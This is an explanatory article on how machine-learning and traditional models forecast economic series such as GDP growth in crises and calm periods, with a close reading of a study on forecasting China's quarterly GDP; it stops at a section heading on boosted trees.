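# How machine-learning forecasts of economic series fare in financial crises and in calm periods, and why model rankings reverse

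## Economic forecasts, the main model families and how they are tested

Economic forecasting means estimating future values of series such as output, unemployment and prices from the data available today. Forecasters usually rank models by average error over many years, most of them calm. The model with the best average may therefore forecast poorly in a crisis, and the best model in one crisis can be among the worst in the next.

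### What forecasters predict, and from how little data

The usual targets are the growth of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), the unemployment rate and inflation. The forecast horizon, $h$, is the number of months or quarters between the forecast date and the outcome. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) uses US data. For a series that grows over time, it forecasts the average growth rate over the whole horizon, $(1/h)\ln(Y_{t+h}/Y_t)$, where $Y_t$ is the level of the series at date $t$. A twelve-month forecast of this kind predicts average monthly growth over the coming year, so a single very bad month has a weight of one twelfth.

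The shortest horizon is the current quarter, and forecasting it is called nowcasting. Statistical offices publish GDP only after a quarter has ended, but monthly figures on industrial output, retail sales or electricity production arrive sooner, so forecasters can use them to estimate growth in the quarter under way. *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) nowcasts China's GDP with about 20 indicators. Growth a year ahead is much harder to forecast, because most of what will affect it has not happened yet. Over 50 years of growth projections for the G7 economies by the OECD (an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries), accuracy fell considerably when the horizon was six or twelve months longer, according to *Lessons from recent OECD experience of macroeconomic forecasting* by Lombardelli, then the OECD's chief economist. An earlier OECD evaluation, *How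 do the OECD Growth Projections for the G7 Economies Perform?*, found that projections one year ahead tended to be too high during slowdowns and anticipated turning points poorly.

Data are scarce at every horizon. The Chinese GDP series that Yang and colleagues use has 128 quarterly values, from 1992 to the end of 2023. Monthly US series are longer, but 40 years of data give only 480 observations. A linear regression on twenty indicators with six lags each (a lag is an earlier value of a series) would have 120 coefficients, nearly as many as the Chinese series has values. Such a regression can overfit, meaning that it matches past data almost perfectly, noise included, and then forecasts badly. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* that with so many predictors even simple linear models are prone to overfitting.

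Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues split every forecast error into three parts. Approximation error arises when the model cannot represent the true relationship, for instance when it fits a straight line to a curve. Estimation error arises because the model is estimated from limited data. The rest is intrinsic error, which no model can remove. More flexible models reduce approximation error but risk more estimation error, and the model families differ mainly in how they balance the two.

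### The model families

An **autoregression** (AR) is a linear forecast from the series' own past values:

$$y_{t+h} = c + \rho_1 y_t + \rho_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + e_{t+h}$$

The constant $c$ and the weights $\rho$ come from a least-squares fit to past data, and $e$ is the error. In a model with one lag, $c = 0.5$ and $\rho_1 = 0.8$, growth of 5% this quarter gives a forecast of 4.5% for next quarter. The autoregression is hard to outperform because it has few coefficients to estimate, so it is the usual benchmark.

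A **factor model** uses information from many indicators without giving each its own coefficient. It condenses them into a few factors, which are weighted averages that capture as much as possible of the indicators' joint movement. A linear regression then forecasts the target from its own lags and the factors. The method suits macroeconomic data because output, employment, orders and sales tend to rise and fall together. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) built a panel of 112 monthly UK indicators for *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* and used at most eight factors in their factor model.

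**Penalised regression** starts with all the indicators but discourages large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, whose strength is set by a number $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ the result is ordinary regression, and as $\lambda$ grows the coefficients shrink towards zero. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients and shrinks all of them a little. The lasso penalises absolute values and sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so it also selects indicators. Chi and colleagues cite an older result that ridge and factor models become equivalent in large samples when the predictors are strongly correlated. The lasso forecasts about as well on such data, but the set of indicators it selects is unstable.

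A **random forest** averages the forecasts of many decision trees, because a single tree is unstable. Each tree sorts past observations into small groups by a chain of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether industrial output grew by more than 5%. To make a forecast, the tree places today's data in one of these groups and averages the outcomes that followed the observations in that group. Each tree is grown on a random sample of the data, with a random subset of indicators available at each split. The UK study uses 500 trees, with at least three observations in every final group. Since every tree's output is a mean of past outcomes, a forest cannot forecast a value above the highest or below the lowest outcome in its training data.

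**Boosted trees** are also sums of trees, but each new tree depends on the ones before it. The procedure fits a small tree, computes the remaining errors, fits the next tree to those errors and repeats. A learning rate between 0 and 1 shrinks each tree's contribution. For example, if the running forecast for a past quarter is 4 and the outcome was 6, the procedure fits the next tree to the gap of 2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the forecast rises to about 4.2. XGBoost, a popular implementation, appears in several studies.

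**Kernel ridge regression** (KRR) grows out of a second way of writing ridge regression. The ridge forecast equals a weighted sum over past dates, in which each date contributes according to how closely its indicators line up with today's. KRR replaces that measure of likeness with a more flexible one, the kernel $K$:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \sum_i \hat\alpha_i \, K(Z_i, Z_t)$$

Here $Z_t$ holds today's indicators, $Z_i$ holds those of past date $i$, and the weights $\hat\alpha_i$ come from the past outcomes and the ridge penalty. The UK study uses the kernel $\exp(-\lVert Z_i - Z_t\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. It equals 1 when two dates have identical indicators and falls towards 0 as their indicators diverge, and $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. The forecast can therefore follow curves without the researcher specifying their shape in advance. Ridge, KRR and the random forest all forecast with a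 weighted sum of past outcomes, but only the forest's weights must be non-negative and add up to one.

**Forecast combination** takes the outputs of several models and forms their average, their median or a weighted average. Yang and colleagues try weights that depend on each model's losses over the previous four, six or eight quarters. In one version the weight is proportional to the inverse of the loss, so a model with a recent total loss of 1 gets three quarters of the weight next to a model with a loss of 3. (They reserve the label "combined model" for something else, a machine-learning method with factors as its inputs.)

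### Testing a model on data it was not fitted to

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that any of these models forecasts well, so researchers use out-of-sample tests, in which each forecast uses only data from before the moment of forecasting. Yang and colleagues first train each model on the 16 quarters from 1992 to 1995, then feed in the indicators for the first quarter of 1996 and record the forecast of that quarter's GDP growth. They then move one quarter ahead, add the newest observation to the training data, re-estimate the model and forecast again, a procedure called an expanding window. A rolling window keeps the training data at a fixed length by dropping the oldest quarter at each step, which is a drawback when there are so few quarters to begin with.

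However, they restart their expanding window as more indicators become available. Training data begin in 1996 for the forecasts of 2000-2003, in 2000 for those of 2004-2009 and in 2005 for those of 2010-2023. The forecast for the first quarter of 2008 therefore uses at most 32 quarters of data, none of them from the Asian financial crisis of 1997-98. The forecast for the first quarter of 2020 uses at most 60, including those of the global financial crisis. Choices like these partly determine which past crises are in a model's training data when a new one arrives.

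Most models also have settings, such as the penalty $\lambda$ or the kernel width $\sigma$, that researchers choose by cross-validation within the training data. In the common K-fold version, the researcher cuts the data into K parts. For each candidate setting, they fit the model on all parts but one, measure the error on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They then use the setting with the smallest average error for the forecast.

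Even a careful replay is easier than real forecasting. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out the indicators' uneven release dates and later revisions. Revisions can be large in a crisis. In a reply to readers of *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, a review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's forecasts, Potter (2011) said that the estimate of US growth in 2008 had moved within three years from mildly negative to -3.3%. The forecasts would have looked less bad against the initial figure.

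### Two ways to average the errors

The test yields a series of errors $e_t$, each the outcome minus the forecast. Two summaries dominate. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, whatever their sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|e_t| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t^2}$$

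Both are in the units of the target, here percentage points. Squaring gives large misses far more weight, and that can change the order of two models. Take ten quarters, nine calm and one in crisis:

| | Error in each calm quarter | Error in the crisis quarter | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Model A is better on MAE and model B on RMSE. The single crisis quarter makes up 63% of A's total absolute error and 96% of its total squared error. The ranking also depends on how many calm quarters the sample contains. With one crisis quarter, A beats B on MAE if there are more than 6 calm quarters, but on RMSE only if there are more than 27, or nearly seven years. A published ranking therefore partly reflects the test period. Whether the gap between the models is larger than chance would produce is a separate question,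 for which there are formal tests of equal accuracy.

The choice between squared and absolute errors also arises in training. A model trained to minimize squared errors estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, while one trained to minimize absolute errors estimates the median, which extreme observations move less. Yang and colleagues train their forests and boosted trees both ways and treat the versions as separate models.

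### Three crises as forecasting problems

According to official accounts of 2008-09, growth forecasts were repeatedly too high. *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* (Pain, Lewis and colleagues, 2014), the OECD's review of its own projections, found that the organisation underestimated first the slowdown and later the weakness of the recovery. In the crisis years, its errors were larger for countries with more open trade and more foreign banks, which suggests that the projections missed how the shock would spread across borders. During the recovery, much of the error came from repeatedly assuming that the euro area's debt crisis would stabilise or ease. The OECD had made errors of similar size during the first oil-price shock of the 1970s.

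In October 2007 the New York Fed's staff forecast US growth of 2.6% for 2008, and the outcome, as estimated in 2011, was 5.9 points lower. Judging by the record of 1986-2006, such a forecast should have landed within 1.3 points of the outcome 70% of the time. Unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 points away from the April 2008 forecast, compared with a 70% band of 0.7 points. The bands were based almost entirely on forecast errors from calm years. Potter reports that the staff's forecasts for 2010 were quite accurate.

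More data would not easily have prevented the large forecast errors of the Great Recession. Ollivaud, Pionnier and Schwellnus (2016), in *Forecasting GDP during and after the Great Recession*, compared the OECD's traditional models, which use five or six indicators, with models that use up to 150. Both performed similarly and made large errors during the recession, even around the date GDP was published. In hindsight, the financial indicators were obviously the relevant ones, but they were very hard to identify at the time.

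The economic effects of the 2020 pandemic were hard to forecast because the shock was unusually large and its cause was new. China's growth fell from 5.8% in the last quarter of 2019 to -6.9% in the next, the first negative figure in the series. The 2008 crisis had reached China through demand for its exports, whereas lockdowns closed businesses directly. Yang and colleagues think this difference is why earlier crises in the training data gave their models only limited help. The OECD responded in June 2020 by publishing two projections, one with a second wave of infections before the end of the year and one without. The extreme months also made later forecasting harder, because an expanding window includes them in the training data. Schorfheide and Song, cited by Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, left those months out of their estimation because they altered the forecasts so much.

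Forecast errors in the inflation surge of 2021-22 came largely from the inputs. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts of mid-2021, and the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of that miss to later rises in energy prices. The Bank takes its path for wholesale energy prices from market expectations, and the markets had not expected Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that other central banks' accuracy worsened to a comparable degree. None of the Bank's benchmarks, including a plain autoregression, would have done better than its own forecasts over the past decade, though the benchmarks it names include no tree-based or kernel method. After 2022 the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly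 too low, which energy prices do not explain. Its staff think it possible that firms and workers now set prices and wages differently, in which case the older data describe a relationship that has since changed.

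## China's GDP growth: two models that tied overall and diverged in the crisis

Yang and colleagues tested 40 methods of forecasting China's quarterly GDP growth on data from 1996 to 2023. From the third quarter of 2005 to the last quarter of 2015, a random forest and a boosted-tree model had almost identical errors overall. The boosted-tree model's error was more than a third smaller than the forest's in 2008-2010, but the forest was more accurate in the remaining quarters.

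### Forty methods and two panels of economists

The models forecast year-on-year growth in China's quarterly real GDP. The indicators cover industrial production, steel, electricity, freight, surveys of purchasing managers, trade, construction, investment and retail sales, as well as GDP growth in the United States, Japan, South Korea and the euro area. Yang and colleagues also tried the money supply, share prices, car sales and industrial profits, but left them out because the series were too short or did not help the forecasts. If they used the final test quarters to judge which series helped, the published errors are somewhat smaller than they would have been in real use. The models also receive indicators for the whole quarter they forecast, including foreign GDP, which would usually arrive too late for a real forecast because China publishes its own GDP first.

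Two of the 40 methods, an autoregression and a factor model, are traditional. Seven machine-learning models use the indicators directly: two random forests, three versions of boosted trees and two versions of XGBoost, one of which adds up small linear models instead of trees. Versions of the same method differ mainly in whether they are trained on squared errors, absolute errors or the Huber loss, which squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size. Ten more models use factors instead of the indicators: the same seven, a lasso and two kernel ridge regressions. Because kernel ridge regression is never run on the raw indicators, its results are harder to interpret. The remaining 21 methods are averages, medians and weighted averages of other models' forecasts.

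Yang and colleagues also compare the models with two panels of economists. Peking University's Langrun forecast collects predictions from the university's China Center for Economic Research and 11 securities firms and research institutions. Yang and colleagues take its errors for the 42 quarters from 2005Q3 to 2015Q4 from Liang, Shen and Huang (2021). The Yicai survey of 18 chief economists supplies 30 quarterly forecasts between 2014 and 2023.

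A ShanghaiTech University page still listed the study by Yang and colleagues as a working paper in July 2026, and no journal version or independent replication seems to exist. This matters because some of the study's tables contain impossible numbers, and several statements in the text do not match the tables.

### Why the two tree models tied

The random forest in this comparison minimises absolute errors in training, and the boosted trees are the tree version of XGBoost. These are the RMSEs in percentage points, with some other methods for comparison:

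| | 2005Q3-2015Q4 (42 quarters) | 2008-2010 (12 quarters) | The other 30 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Median forecast of the seven direct models | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Autoregression | 1.14 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Factor model | 1.19 | 1.68 | 0.91 |
| Kernel ridge regression on factors | 1.24 | 1.61 | 1.04 |

RMSEs themselves do not average across periods, but their squares do. If MSE is the mean squared error and $w$ is the share of crisis quarters in the sample, then

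$$\text{MSE}_{\text{all}} = w \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{crisis}} + (1-w)\cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{other}}$$

Here $w$ is 12/42, or 28.6%. For the forest, the right-hand side is 0.286 × 0.62² + 0.714 × 0.57² = 0.342, and the square root is 0.58. For the boosted trees, it is 0.286 × 0.39² + 0.714 × 0.65² = 0.345, and the square root is 0.59. The forest's error was nearly the same in both periods. The boosted trees were much more accurate than the forest in the crisis and somewhat less accurate outside it, but because 30 of the 42 quarters were outside the crisis, the two models' overall errors were nearly equal.

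The same formula gives the share of crisis quarters at which the two models would tie exactly. Let $D_{\text{crisis}}$ be the boosted trees' advantage in the crisis, 0.62² − 0.39² = 0.232, and let $D_{\text{other}}$ be the forest's advantage elsewhere, 0.65² − 0.57² = 0.098. The break-even share is

$$w^* = \frac{D_{\text{other}}}{D_{\text{other}} + D_{\text{crisis}}} \approx 0.30$$

The forest has the smaller overall error when crisis quarters make up less than that share of the sample, and the boosted trees do when they make up more. The estimate is slightly off because the published errors are rounded. Yang and colleagues also give the full-sample errors to four decimals (0.5845 and 0.5869), which put the break-even share at about 29.4%, less than one percentage point above the actual share. One more crisis quarter of average difficulty, or two fewer quarters outside the crisis, would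 have given the boosted trees the smaller overall error. The overall ranking therefore depended on the sample period, 2005Q3 to 2015Q4, which was chosen to match the dates of the Langrun survey forecasts.

The order is different on mean absolute error (MAE), where the boosted trees score 0.43 and the forest 0.44, because the break-even share on that measure is about 27%, just below the actual 28.6%.

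These results do not show that boosted trees are better in crises generally. The crisis period has only twelve quarters, and XGBoost had the smallest error of 19 single models, so some of its lead is probably luck. Yang and colleagues do not test whether the gap between these two models is larger than chance would produce. Still, XGBoost forecast the crisis period well. Its RMSE was 0.39 over the twelve quarters, so its squared errors add up to about 1.8 and no single miss can have been larger than about 1.4 points. Growth fell quickly in that period. Liu and Tsang (2009), in *China's Real GDP grew 6.1% yoy in Q1 2009*, reported first official figures of 6.8% for the last quarter of 2008 and 6.1% for the next.

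### The other thirty quarters include a boom

It is surprising that a model would forecast better in a crisis than outside one, but the "other" quarters include a boom, which probably explains the result. According to FRED's *National Accounts*, an annual OECD series hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, China's growth did not exceed 10.0% in any year from 2000 to 2003, then reached 11.4% in 2005, 12.7% in 2006 and 14.2% in 2007. In the three crisis years it was 9.7%, 9.4% and 10.6%. The models that forecast 2004-2009 had training data starting in 2000, so in annual terms, growth in the boom was further outside the range of their training data than growth in the crisis. Growth also set a new high each year from 2005 to 2007, and tree models have difficulty forecasting new highs.

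Yang and colleagues do not report errors for the boom years of 2004-2007 alone, but two of their tables give a lower limit. The boosted trees had an RMSE of 0.87 over the 24 quarters of 2004-2009, so their squared errors sum to about 18.2. Their squared errors for all twelve quarters of 2008-2010 sum to only 1.8, so at least 16.3 must come from the 16 quarters of 2004-2007. The model's RMSE in those 16 quarters was therefore at least 1.0, more than twice its crisis error. The same calculation for the forest also gives a lower limit of about 1.0.

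In the steady years of 2014-19, when annual growth slid slowly from 7.5% to about 6%, the boosted trees had a lower RMSE than the forest (0.17 against 0.19). The forest's advantage outside the crisis must therefore come mostly from 2005-07 or 2011-13. The table compares a crisis with a mixture of boom and calm, so it gives little support to the idea that forests are the better choice for calm times.

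Because the expanding window restarts in 2010, the forecasts for the first eight crisis quarters and the last four come from models trained on different data. The later data include additional indicators, such as the purchasing managers' surveys, but the first forecast for 2010 uses only 20 quarters of training data. The study reports a single error for all twelve quarters, so it is impossible to tell how much the switch affected any model's result.

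The median forecast of the direct machine-learning models was about equally accurate in both crises, even though the training data for the first began only in 1992. Its RMSE was 0.38 in the Asian financial crisis of 1997-98 and 0.36 in 2008-2010. Yang and colleagues write that it improved from 0.53 to 0.36 and credit richer data, but in their table 0.53 is the figure for 1996-99. The smaller improvement weakens their explanation.

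Some economists think China's official quarterly growth figures for 2008 to 2016 are too smooth. A small error in those years means that a model forecast the official figures well, but actual growth may have varied more.

### The linear models change places too

The ranking of the autoregression and the factor model also reversed in the crisis. The autoregression had the lower RMSE in 2008-2010 (1.43 against 1.68), and the factor model had the lower RMSE in the other 30 quarters (0.91 against 1.01). Their overall RMSEs would be equal if crisis quarters made up about 20% of the sample. The actual share is 28.6%, so the autoregression has the lower RMSE overall. The factor model has the lower mean absolute error, 0.82 against 0.88, and would keep that lead until crisis quarters made up about half of the sample.

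The factor model may have lost its advantage because it relied on trade indicators. Yang and colleagues calculate Shapley values, which measure how much each indicator moves a model's forecast, averaged over the orders in which the indicators can be added. In the factor model, the value for imports was 0.47 over 2006-2023 and 0.84 in 2008-2010, and the value for exports was 0.40 and 0.62 over the same periods. Chinese trade collapsed in the crisis, but GDP growth did not. For the first quarter of 2009, Liu and Tsang quote an official breakdown in which net exports took only 0.2 points off growth, while consumption added 4.3 and investment 2.0. A model that relied on trade could easily have forecast too deep a slump. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues do not report whether the factor model's forecasts were too low or too high.

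Yang and colleagues describe their benchmark autoregression as a forecast from past GDP growth alone, yet their table of Shapley values shows large contributions from industrial output (0.92), a purchasing managers' index (0.77) and several other indicators. Either the table is wrong or the benchmark used more inputs than they describe. If it used more inputs, beating it means something different from beating the autoregressions in other studies.

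### Kernel models: poor in two crises, best in the third

Kernel ridge regression provides the most dramatic reversal. These are RMSEs for the periods that Yang and colleagues single out, along with the calm years and 2023:

| | 1997-98 | 2008-2010 | 2014-19 | 2020-22 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 1.99 | 2.82 |
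| Kernel ridge regression on factors | 0.79 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Lasso on factors | 1.11 | not reported | 0.15 | 1.68 | 0.53 |

(For 1997-98 only the RMSEs are usable. In the same table, many of the MAEs for 1996-99 are larger than the corresponding RMSEs, which is mathematically impossible.)

The kernel model's error was about twice that of the boosted trees in the Asian crisis and four times in 2008-2010, when it was also worse than the autoregression. In 2020-22 it was less than half that of the trees. The other version of kernel ridge regression, which uses a different kernel, had nearly the same errors as the first throughout. The 15 other single models for which the study gives figures had RMSEs between 1.68 and 4.28 in 2020-22.

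The study has no table of quarterly errors, but its RMSE and mean absolute error limit how large the biggest error could be. The largest error in a period must be at least the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the absolute errors. Boosted trees trained on absolute errors, the worst of the single models, must therefore have missed at least one pandemic quarter by more than 7.5 points. The kernel model cannot have missed any quarter by more than about 3.2 points, since a larger miss alone would have pushed its RMSE above 0.92.

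Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of the training data. Growth in early 2020 was far below anything in the training set. According to the OECD data page *China*, growth a year later was 18.9%, the highest since the series began in 1993. Trees have difficulty with such values, whereas a kernel model can forecast values outside the training range. They argue that the crisis values in 1997-98 were close to the training range, so the kernel model had no advantage. The argument is plausible, but growth in 1998 was also outside the earlier range, though by less. At just under 8%, it was about two points below the lowest year from 1992 to 1996.

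The ability to forecast values outside the training range cannot fully explain the kernel model's lower error in 2020-22, because linear models have it too. The linear version of XGBoost had an RMSE of 2.57 in that period with the raw indicators and 2.94 with factors, worse than the tree version's 1.99. The lasso on factors did better, at 1.68, but its error was still nearly double the kernel model's.

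Annual growth in 2008-2010 was well within the range recorded since 2000, which explains why the kernel model had no advantage in those years but not why it did four times worse than boosted trees. The factors are a more likely cause. In 2008-2010, the random forest trained on squared errors had an RMSE of 0.57 with the raw indicators and 0.96 with factors, and the linear factor model had an RMSE of 1.68, slightly worse than the kernel model. Because Yang and colleagues never ran kernel ridge regression on the raw indicators, their results cannot separate the effect of the kernel from that of the factors. The kernel's effect is clearer in the pandemic. Eight other models used the same factors in 2020-22 and had errors from 1.68 to 4.13, so the kernel model's advantage in that period seems to come from the kernel.

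The choice of training loss also mattered a great deal in the pandemic, and the better choice depended on the inputs. On the raw indicators, boosted trees had an RMSE of 1.74 when trained with the Huber loss and 4.28 when trained on absolute errors. With factors as inputs, the RMSEs were 4.13 and 3.26, respectively. A forecaster choosing between the two versions in 2019 could not have known which would do better.

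In the study's table, the kernel models have RMSEs of 0.20 and 0.21 for 2014-19. Seven of the 17 single models have smaller ones, with the lasso on factors best at 0.15. The table therefore does not support the statement in the text that the kernel models were also better than the other machine-learning models in that period. The study also cites the kernel models' poor result in 2008-2010 as evidence that they have no advantage when growth is "relatively stable", although it counts that period among its three crises.

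The kernel models' lead over 2014-2023 as a whole (an RMSE of 0.57, against 0.94 for the lasso) comes almost entirely from the pandemic. Their mean squared error was lower than the lasso's by 1.68² − 0.92² = 1.98 in the pandemic quarters and higher by 0.20² − 0.15² = 0.018 in 2014-19. One pandemic quarter therefore outweighs roughly 110 quarters like those of 2014-19, or more than 27 years, so the break-even share of pandemic quarters is a little under 1%. With the two tree models, by contrast, a difference of one crisis quarter in 42 decided the ranking. When errors are ten times larger in one period than in another, ranking models by full-sample RMSE is in effect ranking them by the high-error period alone.

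The pandemic was still affecting the forecasts in 2023. Annual growth that year was a little over 5%, yet the boosted trees' RMSE rose to 2.82, and they must have missed at least one quarter by more than 4.5 points. The likely cause is that the indicators compare each month with the same month a year earlier. Activity in spring 2023 therefore looked very strong next to the lockdowns of spring 2022, much as early 2021 had next to early 2020. A tree that grouped a 2023 quarter with early 2021 would forecast far too much growth. Yang and colleagues do not examine this explanation, and four quarters provide little evidence for it.

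### How the economists compare

In the first comparison, the forest and the median forecast of the seven direct models appear to beat the economists on the Langrun panel. Over 2005Q3-2015Q4 their RMSEs were 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.60 for the panel's best member and 0.65 for its average forecast. The models with factors as inputs did worse than the panel, with an RMSE of 0.77 for their median forecast.

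These errors may have been measured against different growth figures, however, because China has repeatedly revised its figures for the boom years. The National Bureau of Statistics of China first reported 2007 growth of 11.4% in its annual statistical bulletin, *2007 年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2008), with quarterly growth between 11.1% and 11.9%. SHINE's *China revises GDP growth to fastest pace of 13% for 2007* reports a later increase from 11.9% to 13.0%, and the current figure is 14.2%. The bureau's *Announcement on Verified GDP Data in 2006 and 2007* (2008) also raised the 2006 figure by half a point to 11.6%, and it now stands at 12.7%.

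An economist who had predicted every first published figure exactly would still have been 2.8 points too low on average in 2007 when measured against today's data, and those four quarters alone would produce an RMSE of at least 0.86 over the 42 quarters. The reported errors of the best Langrun forecasters are all below 0.7, so Liang, Shen and Huang almost certainly measured them against earlier figures. Yang and colleagues do not state which version of the data they used for their models. If they used the revised data, their models had to forecast a much larger boom than the economists did, and the comparison may understate how good the models were. Different data might also explain why a simple linear time-series model in Liang, Shen and Huang's study had an RMSE of 0.87, while the autoregression of Yang and colleagues had 1.14 over the same quarters.

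The second comparison covers the 30 quarters in 2014-2023 for which the Yicai survey has forecasts. In 2014-19, the average and median of the economists' forecasts both had an RMSE of 0.17. The seven direct models did slightly worse, with 0.22 for their average and 0.19 for their median, although the study's text reports the opposite. The models with factors as inputs did better than the economists, with 0.15 and 0.13. These gaps are all smaller than a tenth of a percentage point, the precision with which China publishes its growth rate, so the result is best described as a tie.

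In 2020-22 the economists were far more accurate than the models, even though the models had complete indicators for each quarter. The economists' median forecast had an RMSE of 0.48. On the same quarters, the best combined method, an average with weights based on the previous four quarters' errors, had an RMSE of 1.42, and the median forecast of the seven direct models had 2.35. The kernel model's RMSE of 0.92 is not strictly comparable with the economists' 0.48, because it covers all twelve quarters and the survey has no forecasts for the last quarter of each year.

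Yang and colleagues think economists did better because they could use current information, such as the spread of the virus and the lockdown rules, and understood what it meant for output. They recommend adding public-health data, freight, traffic and news to the models. That may not be enough, since freight was already among the indicators. The study reports that freight had more influence on the machine-learning models during the pandemic, but in its tables freight's Shapley value roughly doubled in the two versions of XGBoost and fell in the five other direct models.

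The ranking had changed again by 2023. Over the three quarters with survey forecasts, the economists' median had an RMSE of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for the median of the factor-based models. The figures for the seven direct models in the same comparison cannot be right. The MAE of their average forecast is reported as 3.51, but none of the seven had an MAE above 2.03 over the full year, and leaving out one quarter could raise that to 2.7 at most.

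Finally, Yang and colleagues test whether the models add anything to the economists' forecasts. Let $e_E$ be the economists' error and $e_M$ the error of a combined model forecast. They estimate

$$e_E = (1-\lambda)(e_E - e_M) + \varepsilon$$

The coefficient $1-\lambda$ is the weight on the model's forecast in the best mixture of that forecast and the economists'. If it is zero, the model adds nothing useful. The twelve estimates lie between -0.08 and 0.16, and only the largest is statistically significant. (The table's "t-statistics" look like standard errors, because a t-statistic of 0.06 could not be significant.) Yang and colleagues conclude that the economists' forecasts contain the information in the models. This is a fair reading for the decade as a whole, but least squares gives most weight to the quarters in which the two forecasts differed most, and those were in the pandemic.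 The test therefore provides little evidence about 2014-19 or 2023, when the factor-based models were at least as accurate as the economists.

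## Tree models and values outside the range of past data

The Chinese tree models made large errors in 2020-22 partly because a forecast that averages past outcomes cannot fall outside their range. This limit is exact for random forests but only approximate for boosted trees, although papers often state it for both.

### How a single tree makes a forecast

A regression tree starts with all past cases in one group. The algorithm tries every indicator and every threshold, divides the cases into those below and those above the threshold, and computes the mean outcome on each side. It keeps the split that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors:

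$$\min_{j,\,c}\left[\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\le c}(y_i-\bar y_1)^2+\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}>c}(y_i-\bar y_2)^2\right]$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of indicator $j$ in case $i$, $c$ is the threshold, and $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ are the mean outcomes of the two groups. The algorithm then splits each group in the same way and stops when a further split would leave too few cases. The final groups are called leaves. The forecast for a new case is the mean outcome in the leaf that the thresholds assign it to.

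Suppose that growth in seven past quarters was 7.5, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10 and 11%, that growth in industrial output put the quarters in the same order, and that each leaf needs at least three cases. Only two splits are possible:

| Split on industrial output | Leaf means | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest three, highest four | 7.83 and 10.00 | 2.17 |
| Lowest four, highest three | 8.13 and 10.33 | 1.85 |

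Without a split the sum would be 10.21. The algorithm chooses the second split and stops, because neither group is large enough to divide again. The tree now forecasts 8.13% for every quarter with weak industrial output, whether output fell by 2% or by 20%, because both values are on the same side of the threshold.

A different indicator might have separated the three weakest quarters from the rest. No leaf of three or more cases can have a lower mean than that group, so 7.83% is the lowest possible forecast from one tree grown on these data. If growth turns out to be 6.4%, the tree misses by at least 1.4 points, however bad the indicators look. (A tree trained on absolute errors forecasts the leaf's median, which cannot be lower than 8% here.)

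### The limit for a forest

A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the cases and averages the trees' forecasts. Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *Local Linear Forests*, write the result as a weighted sum of past outcomes:

$$\hat y(x_0)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i(x_0)\,y_i,\qquad \alpha_i(x_0)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_i\in L_b(x_0)\}}{|L_b(x_0)|}$$

$B$ is the number of trees, $L_b(x_0)$ is the leaf of tree $b$ that today's case $x_0$ falls into, and $|L_b(x_0)|$ is the number of cases in it. Within one tree, each case in the leaf has an equal weight and all others have a weight of zero. The weights are therefore never negative and add up to one, and averaging over the trees preserves both properties. The limit follows in one line:

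$$\hat y(x_0)=\sum_i\alpha_i(x_0)\,y_i\;\ge\;\sum_i\alpha_i(x_0)\,y_{\min}=y_{\min}$$

The same argument with $y_{\max}$ gives the upper limit. The argument does not depend on the indicators, the number of trees or their depth, so no choice of settings removes these limits. *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals* (2023) states the same result.

In practice a forest's forecast stays well short of the limit. When the algorithm draws seven quarters with replacement from the example, about a third of the samples do not contain the 7.5% quarter. Only one in fifteen contains it three times or more, which would allow a leaf to average 7.5%. Even if every tree grouped today's quarter with its three weakest draws, the average over many trees would be about 8.06%.

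The problem is worst for series with a trend. In *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019), a random forest used to forecast corn yields a year ahead could not predict a record yield even when the trend pointed to one, and it did no better than a linear regression. Forecasters reduce the problem by predicting growth rates or changes, because GDP reaches a new high in most years but GDP growth rarely does. The problem remains in booms and crises, when growth itself can fall outside its past range.

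The limit also casts doubt on one of the Chinese results. Yang and colleagues' training data for early 2020 began in 2005 and contained no growth rate below the 5.8% of late 2019. A forest trained on those data would have missed the next quarter's -6.9% by at least 12.7 percentage points. That miss alone would put its RMSE for the twelve quarters of 2020-22 at about 3.7 or more, but they report 2.28. Perhaps their figure leaves out that quarter, the training data already included pandemic quarters, or the forest was trained on something other than growth itself.

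### Boosted trees can leave the range

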